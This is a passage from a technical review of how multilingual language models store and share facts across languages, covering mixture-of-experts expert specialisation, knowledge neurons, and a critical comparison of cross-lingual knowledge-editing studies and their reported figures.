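The many neurons in an expert may have little to do with each other. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied what makes the router choose each expert in gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they took the 20 features of the model's internal state that best predicted the choice, and they grouped the features from all experts into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one cluster if it had a single subject, and into about 16.6 if they were random. They fell into 11.3 on average, so most experts seem to combine many subjects that are only loosely related.

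In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found more consistent specialisation among neurons. They ranked neurons by the size of their contribution, including the router's weight, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer. Two text samples from the same domain, such as medicine or code, shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. The neurons for one domain were spread over experts that also served others, so switching off a whole expert can remove neurons unrelated to the domain being studied.

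A larger problem for XICI is that an expert can run for most facts and still contribute something different to each. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) added noise to the subject of a prompt and then restored parts of the model to their original state. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring one expert in layer 44 recovered 51.4% as much of the preference for the right answer as restoring all the experts in that layer. The router had chosen this expert for at least half of the facts used to find it. Yet inserting the expert's output from a different fact gave no benefit, so the output must have contained something specific to the fact.

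XICI would probably miss this expert, both because the expert looks like a generalist and because XICI excludes layer 44. In Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer and runs two of them for each token, Lu and colleagues found a specific effect for the chosen pair of experts but not for any single expert.

Researchers could combine the approaches by finding experts with XICI and then scoring the neurons inside them. Each expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, so limiting the search to 20 experts would reduce it from about a million neurons to 20,480. For experts that run in every language, including generalists, researchers could compare neuron activations between right and wrong answers, which might reveal differences that don't appear in the router's weights.

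## Editing a fact in one language and checking the others

Unlike suppression and amplification, an edit changes the model's weights, so it can affect every later prompt in every language. If a model stores Austria's capital only once, changing it to London in English should also change the answer to "Londres" in French and "Lontoo" in Finnish. "London" is a better test answer than "Graz" because all three languages spell "Graz" the same way, so an edit that only made that word more likely would look like a change to a shared fact.

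Most studies report three measures. Reliability is the share of edited facts for which the model gives the new answer, generality is the same share when the questions are paraphrased, and locality is the share of answers to unrelated questions that stay unchanged. In a cross-lingual test, the researcher edits in one language and calculates all three in another.

### Erasing and rewriting a neuron

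Cao and colleagues edit a fact by changing the value vector v of each of its neurons:

- erasure: v becomes 0
- update: v becomes v − λ₁E(old answer) + λ₂E(new answer)

E is the embedding, the vector that represents a word in the model, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the change. Erasure works like suppression, except that it removes the neuron's contribution from every prompt. After an update, the neuron makes the model more likely to output "London" whenever the neuron is active, even if the prompt isn't about Austria.

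Cao and colleagues use the English embeddings even when they test other languages. With a French prompt, the edit would therefore push the model towards "London" rather than "Londres", unless later layers convert the word. They found a high proportion of their language-agnostic neurons in the last few layers, which leaves few later layers to do this.

### AMIG's shared neurons

AMIG's paper presents its shared neurons as a way to correct a fact in all languages with one edit, but its editing experiment uses only the suppression and amplification described earlier, without writing a new answer into the model.

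In mBERT, changing the shared neurons had a higher success rate in Chinese than changing both languages' neurons in turn (7.175 against 4.092), but a lower one in English (2.359 against 3.800). mGPT shows the same pattern. In discussing this comparison, Chen and colleagues give only the Chinese figures. They conclude that editing each language separately doesn't guarantee better results, and suggest that several edits may confuse the model.

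Each language's neurons include the shared ones, so changing both sets means changing the shared neurons plus the language-specific ones. In English, this made the effect much more selective, which suggests that a good part of it comes from neurons outside the shared set. In Chinese, the extra neurons may have lowered the ratio by affecting unrelated facts more. The experiment compares only different sets of neurons found by AMIG, so it doesn't test Chen and colleagues' claim that their method is better than existing cross-lingual editing models.

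### MATRICE's edits and their side effects

Cao and colleagues did rewrite weights. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B in percent, averaged over seven languages.

| | Random neurons | AMIG | MATRICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: reliability | 40.85 | 50.29 | 68.23 |
| Erasure: generality | 35.81 | 44.53 | 61.52 |
| Erasure: locality | 7.10 | 9.16 | 10.12 |
| Update: reliability | 46.08 | 50.29 | 71.72 |
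| Update: generality | 39.30 | 46.28 | 68.49 |
| Update: locality | 7.80 | 10.55 | 11.87 |

Erasing MATRICE's neurons has a clearly larger effect on the chosen facts than erasing random neurons. But it also changes about nine in ten unrelated answers (a locality of 10.12). Cao and colleagues explain that high reliability in several languages requires a low threshold, which selects a relatively large number of neurons and damages other facts. This explanation is reasonable, but it undermines their claim to have located the facts precisely, because the selected neurons affect almost every other answer too.

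The erasure results look even less selective when we compare reliability with locality. The paper doesn't define a successful erasure separately, but it presumably means that the correct answer no longer comes first. If so, erasing a fact's neurons removed the right answer 68% of the time and changed unrelated answers 90% of the time. The model may answer many of the unrelated prompts with little confidence, so that even a small disturbance changes the answer. Reporting locality only for facts the model knows would make the two numbers easier to compare.

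An update can succeed without finding the original fact because the update formula adds the new answer directly. Writing the new answer into random neurons produced that answer 46% of the time on average, almost two-thirds of MATRICE's rate.

Some of the published numbers also need checking. MATRICE's seven reliability scores for updates in mGPT (69.60, 58.30, 54.70, 58.65, 56.60, 56.30 and 57.35) are identical, in the same order, to the first seven scores that *MEMLA* reports for PMET, a different editing method. The two papers use different measures, and six of the seven scores are for a different language in each paper. All seven of MATRICE's generality scores for mGPT also appear in PMET's results. These matches can hardly be a coincidence, so at least one of the tables probably contains figures from the wrong experiment. AMIG's average reliability is also the same for erasure and update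 in three of the four models, although the scores for individual languages differ. The exact figures deserve little weight until someone repeats the experiments.

### Correcting wrong answers and learning new ones

Cao and colleagues corrected wrong answers by doubling the neurons' activations. The gains were larger in stronger models, and they attribute this to richer knowledge in the neurons. But the search for neurons uses the correct answer, so the gains could also be larger because stronger models are easier to steer.

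A researcher could separate these explanations by repeating the search with a wrong answer. For Austria's capital, they would find the neurons that promote "Salzburg" in each language and double those. If the model then says "Salzburg" about as often as it says "Wien" after the original procedure, the gain doesn't reveal hidden knowledge. Doubling random neurons can't separate the explanations because no one selected those neurons to promote an answer.

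In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained models on facts the models had gotten wrong, changing only the parameters of selected neurons. The table shows Llama 3's accuracy in percent on these new facts and on old facts it had gotten right before training.

| Parameters trained | English, new | English, old | Finnish, new | Finnish, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 75.42 | 40.36 | 45.28 |
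| Random neurons | 64.29 | 72.17 | 38.27 | 43.39 |
| AMIG's neurons | 81.47 | 79.28 | 49.38 | 47.32 |
| MATRICE's neurons | 98.26 | 86.39 | 59.32 | 52.28 |

In English, training only MATRICE's neurons taught the model almost all the new facts, and the model forgot fewer old ones. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that the neurons already stored facts. They may just be a convenient place to add new ones. The model didn't know the new facts before training, and Cao and colleagues had selected the neurons using the complete dataset, including the correct answers for those facts.

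The interpretation of the Finnish results depends on whether the training used Finnish prompts, a detail missing from the paper. If it used only English prompts, 59.32% in Finnish would be evidence that new facts can spread between languages. If it used Finnish prompts, it would be strange that training the whole model reached only 40% on the facts being taught, since full training can make any change that training a few neurons can.

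### Editors built on shared neurons

*MEMLA* edits both shared and language-specific neurons. It uses low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two small trainable matrices, BA, to a large weight matrix. A mask M, with ones in the rows of the chosen neurons and zeros elsewhere, limits the change to those neurons:

ΔW = (BA) ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. *MEMLA* trains one such update for each kind of neuron and adds both to the model.

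The test used mGPT and a new dataset of over 9,000 facts in 12 languages. It counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more likely than the original, even if a third answer is more likely than both. With English edits, *MEMLA* averaged 74.38% success in the other 11 languages, compared with 71.48% for ordinary fine-tuning and 70.50% for MEMIT, an editor that rewrites feed-forward weights for many facts at once. With Chinese edits, *MEMLA* averaged 65.52% in the other languages and MEMIT 58.46%. In Chinese itself, both succeeded almost every time.

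These percentages overstate how well edits transfer to other languages, because even a failed edit scores fairly high. The editor MEND succeeded on only 35% of English edits when tested in English, yet scored 48% in the other languages. *MEMLA*'s score of 65.52% may therefore be less than 20 points above what it would get with no transfer.

*MEMLA*'s ablations are more informative about shared neurons. Average success across languages fell from 65.52% to 61.20% without the update to shared neurons, and to 60.86% without the update to language-specific neurons. If edits carried over between languages mainly through shared neurons, removing their update should have lowered success more. Part of the explanation is that *MEMLA* defines language-specific neurons loosely, including neurons found in 11 of the 12 languages.

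Locality was poor here too. The edited model scored only 9 to 10 out of 100 on questions about similar subjects in other languages. This measure compares its answers with the correct ones, not with its earlier answers, so some of the low score may come from questions mGPT already got wrong before the edit. The masks helped; with Chinese edits, removing the mask for language-specific neurons lowered the score from 10.08 to 2.57.

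*MEMLA* also tested whether the model could use an edited fact in multi-step reasoning, such as finding the capital of the country where the games company Ubisoft is based. After an edit in Chinese, MEMLA scored 82.69 on these questions in Chinese but averaged only 5.62 in the other languages, while MEMIT scored 16.50 and 1.74. MEMLA's edits therefore often make the new answer more likely in another language without enabling the model to reason with the new fact in that language.

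Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, take a different approach called LU-LAFNs. Their method works in four steps:

1. Write 30 paraphrases of the question in each language with another language model.
2. Count how often each neuron's activation is above zero, keep the neurons that fire often enough, and take the intersection across languages.
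3. Find a single set of changes to these neurons' activations that produces the right new answer in every language.
4. Store the changes outside the model and apply them only when a question contains the edited subject.

The selection is very broad. For Qwen2-7B, the threshold is zero, so a neuron qualifies if it fires even once in each language. It is hard to argue that such neurons are specific to one fact.

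In Llama 3.1 8B, LU-LAFNs averaged 74.91 over all measures in English and Chinese, compared with 67.40 for the best adapted weight editor. Its locality score is a perfect 100 because of step 4, which keeps unrelated questions from triggering the change. Its lead is nearly the same without locality (66.6 against 59.2). It did somewhat worse than its closest rival at applying the new fact to related questions (29.84 against 35.87 in English).

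This is good evidence that one set of activation changes can produce the right answer in two languages. But the method is given the new answer in both languages, so the result isn't evidence that an edit in one language would also change the answer in the other. A shared set of neurons could also combine separate changes for English and Chinese, much as one matrix can store many facts.

### Editing between Chinese and English

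Most editing datasets are translations from English. *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) instead starts from Chinese, with 1,010 facts about subjects such as Chinese history and literature. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the facts, and human reviewers checked them. Each fact comes with a false answer for the edit to insert.

After 1,000 Chinese edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B scored 63.21% for reliability in Chinese but 19.55% in English. After 1,000 English edits, it scored 75.47% in English and 44.42% in Chinese. English edits seem to carry over to Chinese more than twice as well as Chinese edits carry over to English.

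That difference is probably an artifact of the scoring. Hu and colleagues score each token of an answer separately, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit. PMET, whose edits mostly failed in this model, scored between 41.8% and 43.2% in Chinese and between 19.5% and 19.9% in English, whichever language it edited. MEMIT's cross-lingual scores also stayed close to these levels when the number of edits fell from 1,000 to 100 or 10. Scores of around 43% in Chinese and 19.5% in English may therefore be what the model gets when an edit has no effect. If so, almost nothing carried over in either direction. Publishing the unedited model's scores would settle this.

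Hu and colleagues also compared how edits change the model's internal vectors. The Chinese and English changes were nearly orthogonal, and editing both languages together produced almost exactly their sum. The researchers conclude that the model stores multilingual knowledge in separate subspaces. But unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to orthogonal. The result shows that the two edits have little in common. This would be surprising only if two edits to the same fact in one language had much more in common.

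### Why an English edit may not reach Hindi

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*. They examined three editors, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which all calculate a change to the matrix of value vectors. ROME edits one fact at a time, MEMIT edits many, and AlphaEdit adds a restriction meant to protect existing knowledge.

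Take an English edit that changes Austria's capital. When the model reads "Austria", the edited layer produces a list of activations, k₁. (Verma and colleagues call this whole list a "key", which differs from the earlier use of the word for one column of a matrix.) ROME changes the weights so that k₁ now adds an extra vector r₁ to the layer's output, which leads to the new answer. The Hindi name for Austria produces different activations, k₂, and therefore receives only part of the change, αr₁. The fraction is

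α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

where C records which activation patterns are common in ordinary text, so that C⁻¹ gives those patterns less weight. If both languages produce the same activations, α is 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, α reached about 0.4 for German near layer 12 but stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu in every layer. This is the key mismatch: the Hindi prompt hardly triggers the English edit.

There is also a value mismatch. To produce the new answer in Hindi, the layer might need to add a different vector, r₂, which we can split into a part that points along r₁ and a part at right angles to it:

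r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥

The difference between what Hindi needs and what it receives is r₂ − αr₁. Its squared length, relative to that of r₁, is

(γ − α)² + |r⊥|²/|r₁|²

For Hindi at layer 20, the averages were α = 0.025, γ = 0.231 and |r⊥|/|r₁| = 0.901. If we treat these as the values for a single fact, the two terms are 0.04 and 0.81, so about 95% of the squared error comes from r⊥. A stronger English edit would not remove this error, because the edit only acts along r₁. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact lowered |r⊥|/|r₁| only to about 0.8.

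The next table shows how editing facts in English with AlphaEdit affected Llama 3.1 8B's answers on the CounterFact dataset. Efficacy is the percentage of facts for which the new answer became more likely than the original. The last column converts the average change in the two answers' log-probability ratio into a multiple.

| Test language | Efficacy | New answer's probability relative to the original |
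|---|---|---|
| English | 96.99 | 2,600 times as high as before |
| German | 89.61 | 100 times |
| Hindi | 58.74 | 1.3 times |
| Chinese | 57.86 | 1.2 times |
| Urdu | 54.08 | 1.2 times |

The edit barely changed the probabilities in Urdu, although an efficacy of 54.08% suggests partial success. Even the German result is about 25 times weaker than the English one, though it looks nearly as good.

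Verma and colleagues then trained the model to represent the same fact more similarly across languages and repeated the ROME edits. For Urdu, α rose from 0.015 to 0.517 and efficacy from 46.70% to 59.22%. For Hindi, α rose from 0.025 to 0.618, but efficacy hardly changed. For German, α rose from 0.212 to 0.858, while efficacy fell from 72.62% to 61.17%. The part at right angles stayed large in all four languages. So reducing the key mismatch isn't enough for reliable transfer. The training also lowered accuracy on XNLI, a language-understanding test, by 4 to 8 points.

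The geometry explains little of the variation in the results, since the correlation between the size of the mismatch and the loss from editing in English instead of the target language was only 0.11 to 0.22. Gemma 3 4B also behaved differently from Llama. AlphaEdit's English edits on CounterFact raised the log-probability ratio by 13.8 in English and by 9.9 in Urdu, far more than the 1.9 from editing in Urdu. The English edits may have used something the two languages share, or they may have pushed the model towards the new answers more crudely.

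### Why failed transfer does not prove separate storage

An edit can change the model's answer without changing the fact it originally stored. ROME adds a new response to the activations that "Austria" produces in English. If the Finnish name produces different activations, it won't trigger the new response, and the model will keep answering "Wien" from what it had stored before, which could be a Finnish copy of the fact or one that all languages share. Hase and colleagues' critique implies that the layer where an edit works need not be the layer where the model stores the fact. Verma and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out shared representations.

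The new answer also takes a different form in each language. An editor chooses r₁ to make the model output "London" and r₂ to make it output "Lontoo", so part of the mismatch could come from producing different words, even if the model has a single representation of the city.

Verma and colleagues' comparison within English shows that a mismatch proves little. For 21 facts, they measured |r⊥|/|r₁| between the original English prompt and other ways of expressing the same fact.

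| Compared with the original English prompt | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.718 |
| English with subject and answer reversed | 0.829 |
| German | 0.826 |
| Urdu | 0.920 |
| Hindi | 0.941 |
| Chinese | 1.031 |

Most of the mismatch already appears between two English wordings. Translating the prompt into German makes no more difference than rewording "The capital of X is Y" as "Y is the capital of X". Since a mismatch between English wordings hardly suggests that a model has a separate store of facts for each wording, the German result is no reason to infer a separate German store. The larger values for Urdu, Hindi and Chinese do show an additional effect of language, but it is much smaller than the total mismatch.

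The choice of editor can also reverse the result. With ROME in Llama 3.1 8B, editing CounterFact facts in Hindi raised the log-probability ratio in Urdu by only 0.07, compared with 1.12 for editing in Urdu, which suggests that the two languages share almost nothing. With AlphaEdit, Hindi edits raised the ratio in Urdu by 0.71 and Urdu edits by 0.68, which suggests that a Hindi edit works as well in Urdu as an Urdu edit. But AlphaEdit's Chinese edits also raised the ratio in Urdu by 0.71, so the increase may reflect a general shift rather than a special link between Hindi and Urdu.

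*MEMLA*'s comparison with IKE, an editor that puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, gives another reason for caution. With the fact supplied in English, mGPT preferred the new answer in other languages about 92% of the time, compared with 74% for *MEMLA*'s weight edits. The model can evidently carry a fact from one language to another when the fact is in the prompt, even if it often fails to do so after its weights are edited.

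For the Austrian example, a researcher should therefore compare the French and Finnish results with results for new English wordings, including "London is the capital of". If the edit fails on the reversed English sentence as often as it does in French, the French failure is better evidence about the editing method than about how the model divides its knowledge between languages.

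## Where languages share a fact and how the sharing arises

Studies disagree about which layers of a model different languages share. Chen and colleagues found language-independent knowledge neurons mainly in the last one or two layers of mBERT and mGPT, and Cao and colleagues found a significant proportion of theirs in the last few layers. But Tang and colleagues found that language-specific neurons in Llama 2 cluster near the input and the output, and Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models process languages most similarly in their middle layers. Language-independent neurons seem out of place in the last layers if those layers turn an answer into words of a particular language.

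### Last layers or middle layers?

Chen and colleagues suggest that facts independent of language are high-level features, which a model can encode only in its last few layers. But their search also favours late layers, because it scores neurons by their effect on the answer's probability. A neuron near the output can promote the answer word directly, whereas a neuron in the middle affects it through many later ones. Niu and colleagues used the same kind of score in BERT to find neurons for grammar rather than facts, and those were in the upper layers too.

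The threshold also affects how many knowledge neurons are found in each layer. Suppose 100 neurons in layer 6 each raise the answer's probability by 0.006, while a single neuron in layer 12 raises it by 0.15. Layer 6 contributes four times as much in total, but a threshold of 0.2 times the highest score is 0.03, so only the neuron in layer 12 passes. Counting knowledge neurons per layer therefore shows which layers contain neurons with large individual effects, and these may not be the layers that contribute most in total.

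This can't be the whole explanation, because in mGPT the same method found knowledge neurons in the early, middle and final layers. Only those common to English and Chinese were nearly all in the final layers. Keeping only the neurons found in both languages may partly cause this, since it removes borderline neurons far more often than strong ones, and layers with many borderline neurons would lose most of them.

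Detecting sharing also depends on token position, because a search at the blank misses any sharing that happens earlier, at the subject's name, where Yona and colleagues found their entity cells.

Neurons near the output can also be shared across languages. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-7B answers two-step questions, such as what the capital is of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen. The neurons that several languages shared were concentrated in the deeper layers. One, in layer 24 of 28, promotes both "Washington" and its Chinese equivalent, and another, in layer 21, does the same for "USA". Neurons like these can contribute to the answer in either language, while other neurons determine which of the two names the model produces.

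The type of model also makes a difference. Ai and colleagues took English sentences, replaced the subject with its name in another language, and compared the model's internal vectors with those for the original sentence. The similarity fell until the middle layers in most of the masked and encoder-decoder models, but rose until the middle layers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They also extracted a provisional answer at every layer. In Llama, the answers for the two versions agreed more from the middle layers on, then less again in the last layer. Much of the evidence for shared middle layers comes from left-to-right models like Llama, so it may not apply to mBERT.

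Whole-vector similarity can also mislead, because the vector carries the topic and grammar of the sentence, and two very similar vectors can still differ in the part that determines the answer. The findings are compatible if languages share neurons for names in the early layers, much of the general processing in the middle layers, and some neurons that promote answers near the end, alongside language neurons. To test this, researchers would have to score neurons at every token position and report each layer's total effect as well as the number of neurons that pass the threshold.

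### From a Finnish prompt to a Finnish answer

Suppose a model can't complete the Finnish prompt "Itävallan pääkaupunki on" ("The capital of Austria is") with "Wien". It may never have learned the fact. It may have learned the fact but fail to connect "Itävallan" with the information it stores about Austria. Or it may retrieve Vienna but fail to produce the Finnish name. Three checks help distinguish these cases.

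| Check | The fact is absent | The prompt doesn't reach it | The answer doesn't come out in Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in English | Wrong | "Vienna" | "Vienna" |
| Add "Austria" to the Finnish prompt | Wrong | Often "Wien" | Still wrong |
| Look for "Vienna" in the later layers during the Finnish prompt | Ranks low | Ranks low | Ranks high |

The checks can't show whether the languages share the fact. A model that stored the fact only for English would produce results like those in the middle column, because the English name could give the Finnish prompt access to the English copy.

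Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, examined how much of the inconsistency in factual recall between languages comes from names. They tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. For each of the 136 language pairs, they asked the model to translate the subject and answer of every fact in both directions, and then to recall the fact in both languages. They measured consistency as the number of facts the model got right in both languages divided by the number it got right in at least one. In every model, language pairs with better translation also had higher consistency, with correlations above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for answers.

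These correlations don't show that translating names well causes consistent recall. A model that has read a lot of Spanish and little Hebrew will probably be better at both tasks in Spanish.

In Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of the four translations succeeded in 99% of cases, where a case is one fact in one pair of languages. Yet the model recalled the fact in both languages in only 60% of cases. Its average accuracy was 71%, which implies that it was right in exactly one language in about 21% of cases and in neither in about 18%. Every translation failed in at most 2% of the cases where the model was wrong in at least one language. In OLMo 2 1B, which was trained mainly on English, that share was as much as 46%.

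Liu and colleagues call alignment a prerequisite for consistency, and their results support this, since models rarely recalled a fact in both languages if all four translations of the names failed. But in the more multilingual models, all four fail too rarely to explain much of the inconsistency. The test is also lenient, since one success out of four counts as alignment, and translating "Itävalta" after three worked examples may be easier than recognising "Itävallan" in the middle of a question.

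They tested the second possibility in the table more directly by adding the English name in brackets after the original name, as in "Itävallan (Austria) pääkaupunki on".

| Model | Accuracy | With English name | Consistency | With English name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
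| OLMo 2 1B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Using the English name corrected about a sixth of Llama's wrong answers and almost a quarter of those of the larger OLMo model. In these cases, the model evidently stored the fact and could produce the answer in the right language, but didn't retrieve it from the original name. The remaining errors could come from missing facts, output failures, or difficulty with the relation in the prompt rather than the name.

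*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) intervened inside the model instead. According to Liu and colleagues, it found that inconsistent answers often arise because a model underuses its reliable, English-centred way of recalling facts. Adding suitable vectors in the middle layers reactivated this process and improved recall in other languages.

Sun and colleagues conclude that languages share the knowledge, and that errors arise when attention fails to route information to it. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B about Anna Faris in Italian, an attention head that picks out "America" in English picked out "Canada", and the model answered "Toronto". When they multiplied the activity of the neurons for America by ten and reversed that of the neurons for Canada, it answered "Washington". Of the ten most important heads in each language, 70% were the same in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic.

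This conclusion is too strong, because the researchers traced failures by comparing questions that the model answered correctly in English and wrongly in another language, which excluded facts missing from both. On their full test set, accuracy was only 23% even in English. The Italian example also has the usual problem with amplification, because the researchers already knew the answer when they chose the neurons for America.

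In a better test, they tried to repair the model by training only the 40 most important attention heads on Japanese examples, which raised average accuracy across eight languages from 15.3% to 18.6%. But training the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead still raised it to 17.6%, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on choosing the most important heads.

Other failures occur at the output. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind *Alignment without Transfer*, tracked the right answer's rank across the layers of OLMo 2 7B. When the prompt was in Spanish, "London" rose towards the top in the later layers, while the Spanish form, "Londres", stayed far down. The same happened with a Chinese prompt. *PolyFact* cites *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) for the general finding that a model may retrieve an answer in the middle layers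 and then fail to convert it into the language of the prompt.

Two hand-picked examples can't show how common this is. Also, reading an intermediate vector as a word favours English in a model trained mainly on English. "London" may be the nearest word to the model's representation of the city, whichever language the model is about to use.

### Which facts did mBERT learn from another language?

A model that uses the same neurons for a fact in two languages may still have been trained on text stating that fact in both. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared mBERT's neurons with its training text.

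They also compared which facts mBERT answered correctly in each language. mBERT tended to get the same facts right in neighbouring languages such as Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, but the overlap in active neurons described earlier showed no consistent geographical pattern. A likely reason is that people in neighbouring countries write about many of the same things, so a model can learn the same facts from separate texts and store them with different neurons.

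To find facts that had moved between languages, Zhao and colleagues searched each language's Wikipedia, which mBERT was trained on, for passages of up to 512 tokens containing both the subject and the answer. If no passage contained both and mBERT still answered correctly, the fact might have come from another language. Afrikaans and Albanian had several such facts. Some remained in Albanian, Slovenian and Galician after the researchers excluded answers that mBERT could copy or guess from a name. They conclude that facts transfer between languages, but only to a limited extent.

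The search can miss sentences that state a fact and count passages that don't. The Finnish sentence "Itävallan pääkaupunki on Wien" states that Vienna is the capital of Austria, but an exact search would miss it because it doesn't contain the dictionary form "Itävalta". The fact would then look as if it had come from another language. Conversely, a passage about a train from Vienna to Salzburg may mention Austria without stating that Vienna is its capital. Even when a sentence does state the fact, mBERT could have learned it mainly from English, and the only way to find out is to change the training text.

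### Removing facts from the training text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed information about 500 facts from Persian text in several ways. They then took a small model trained on English, with 572 million parameters, and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of the Persian text. They tested whether the model preferred the right answer to four wrong ones. The wrong answers were close alternatives, such as a country's largest city other than its capital, so that a vague association would help little.

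| Persian training text | Persian accuracy, all facts | Facts it gets right in English | Facts it gets wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Subject only in neutral, made-up sentences | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
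| With a similar amount removed at random | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

Even with sentences that mention both the subject and the answer removed, the model did better than the English-only model on facts it got wrong in English. It had probably inferred them from neighbouring Persian sentences. Searches like Zhao and colleagues' could miss such evidence too, although theirs covered longer passages.

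Removing every mention of the subject worked better. On facts the model got wrong in English, accuracy fell to 24.4%, the same as without Persian training. On facts it got right in English, accuracy was 39.9%, compared with 27.5% without Persian training. The loss of text doesn't explain the fall from 59.7%, because removing text at random didn't lower accuracy.

If the model guesses correctly 27.5% of the time when it doesn't know a fact, it could recall about 17% of its English facts in Persian without ever having seen the subject's name in Persian text. With the complete Persian text, the same calculation gives 44%. Oji and colleagues call the transfer very limited, which is fair because most of the English facts didn't carry over, but 17% is still more than a third of the rate with the full text.

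But the experiment removes the name as well as the fact. A model that has never seen "Einstein" in Persian script has to work out who is meant from the spelling alone, so some of the failures may be failures to recognise the name. The neutral sentences, which show the name without any facts, were meant to address this, but they made the results worse. Oji and colleagues suggest that repeating similar sentences taught the model a shallow Persian version of the name. However, accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points both for facts the model got right in English and for those it got wrong, and the gap between the two groups stayed at about 16 points. The sentences therefore seem to have made the model's Persian answers worse in general, without specifically reducing transfer.

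Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in the English text. With all Persian mentions removed, accuracy stayed close to the guessing level for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English, but reached 46% to 51% for those that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times. This fits the idea that a model needs a firm representation in one language before it can use it in another. But famous subjects also have names that are easier to recognise from their sound, which could produce part of the pattern.

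Facts about Persian subjects transferred at a rate of 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for general facts. But the Persian sample is tiny, because the model answered only 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts (21.1%) correctly in English, and six of those transferred.

Other work, including *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), had already linked transfer to frequency. That paper, which shares several authors with the study of entity alignment, follows consistency between languages as a model trains. It didn't separate how often a fact appears in English from how often the model sees it in the other language, whereas removing text does. Its results also point to a second way for two languages to agree. Liu and colleagues cite it to explain the few facts that models recalled in both languages despite failing every translation. They suggest that a model can memorise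 the whole sentence separately in each language, in which case its answers would be consistent without any sharing.

English and Persian are a hard pair because they use different scripts and have almost no tokens in common, and the model was very small by current standards. The result is good evidence that training one model on two languages doesn't automatically make it share facts between them, but the 17% rate may not apply to English and French, or to a model a thousand times as large.

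### Asking in several languages

Larger models seem to store many facts that they can't recall directly in the language of the question. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) told six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, to translate a question into another language, answer it there, and translate the answer back. The models were given no outside information. The table shows accuracy on about 18,000 questions in 13 languages from CLIKE, a set of facts that appear in Wikipedia in all of these languages.

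| Way of answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly, in the language of the question | 54.6% |
| After reasoning in the language of the question | 62.1% |
| Through English | 66.2% |
| Through a language the model chooses after considering where the fact comes from | 70.4% |
| Majority of 13 attempts in the language of the question | 61.2% |
| Majority of answers through 13 languages | 72.3% |
| Majority of 13 attempts, each through a language the model chooses | 75.0% |
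| At least one right answer through 13 languages | 86.3% |

Changing the language helped much more than making extra attempts in the language of the question. Thirteen attempts in that language did no better than one, so extra computation doesn't explain the gains. The last row overstates what the models know, since 13 attempts give a model 13 chances to guess correctly.

Accuracy improved most on questions in languages the models handled badly. With 13 attempts through chosen languages, it rose from 39.3% to 73.8% in Japanese and from 37.3% to 66.6% in Chinese, but only from 66.5% to 77.7% in English. Much of the gain in Japanese and Chinese therefore came from reaching facts the models could already recall in English and similar languages.

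ECLeKTic's facts come from articles that exist in only one language's Wikipedia. If a model could recall such a fact only in its original language, answering through that language should score far higher than any other method. It scored 51.0%, while letting the model choose the language scored 53.1%. Compared with answering directly, going through English added 9 points and letting the model choose added 15, so English must have scored about 47%. The original language was therefore only about four points better than English, even for facts without an English Wikipedia article. Either these facts also appeared in English elsewhere in the training data, or training made them accessible across languages.

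These results seem to support sharing more than the Persian experiment does, but the two tests measure different things. Oji and colleagues tested whether a fact learned in English directly affects the model's choice between Persian sentences. Diskind and colleagues let the model write out a translation first, which gives it the name in a form it has learned. A model with separate stores for English and Japanese could show the same gains if it could translate. So the gains show that the model often has the fact even when it answers wrongly in Japanese, but not that Japanese and English prompts use the same neurons.

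The method also made answers more consistent between languages than the rise in accuracy would predict. For the vote across 13 languages, the difference was 6 points. Some of this arises because the vote uses the same 13 languages whatever language the question is in, so two versions of a question will tend to pick up the same mistakes.

### Training a model to be consistent

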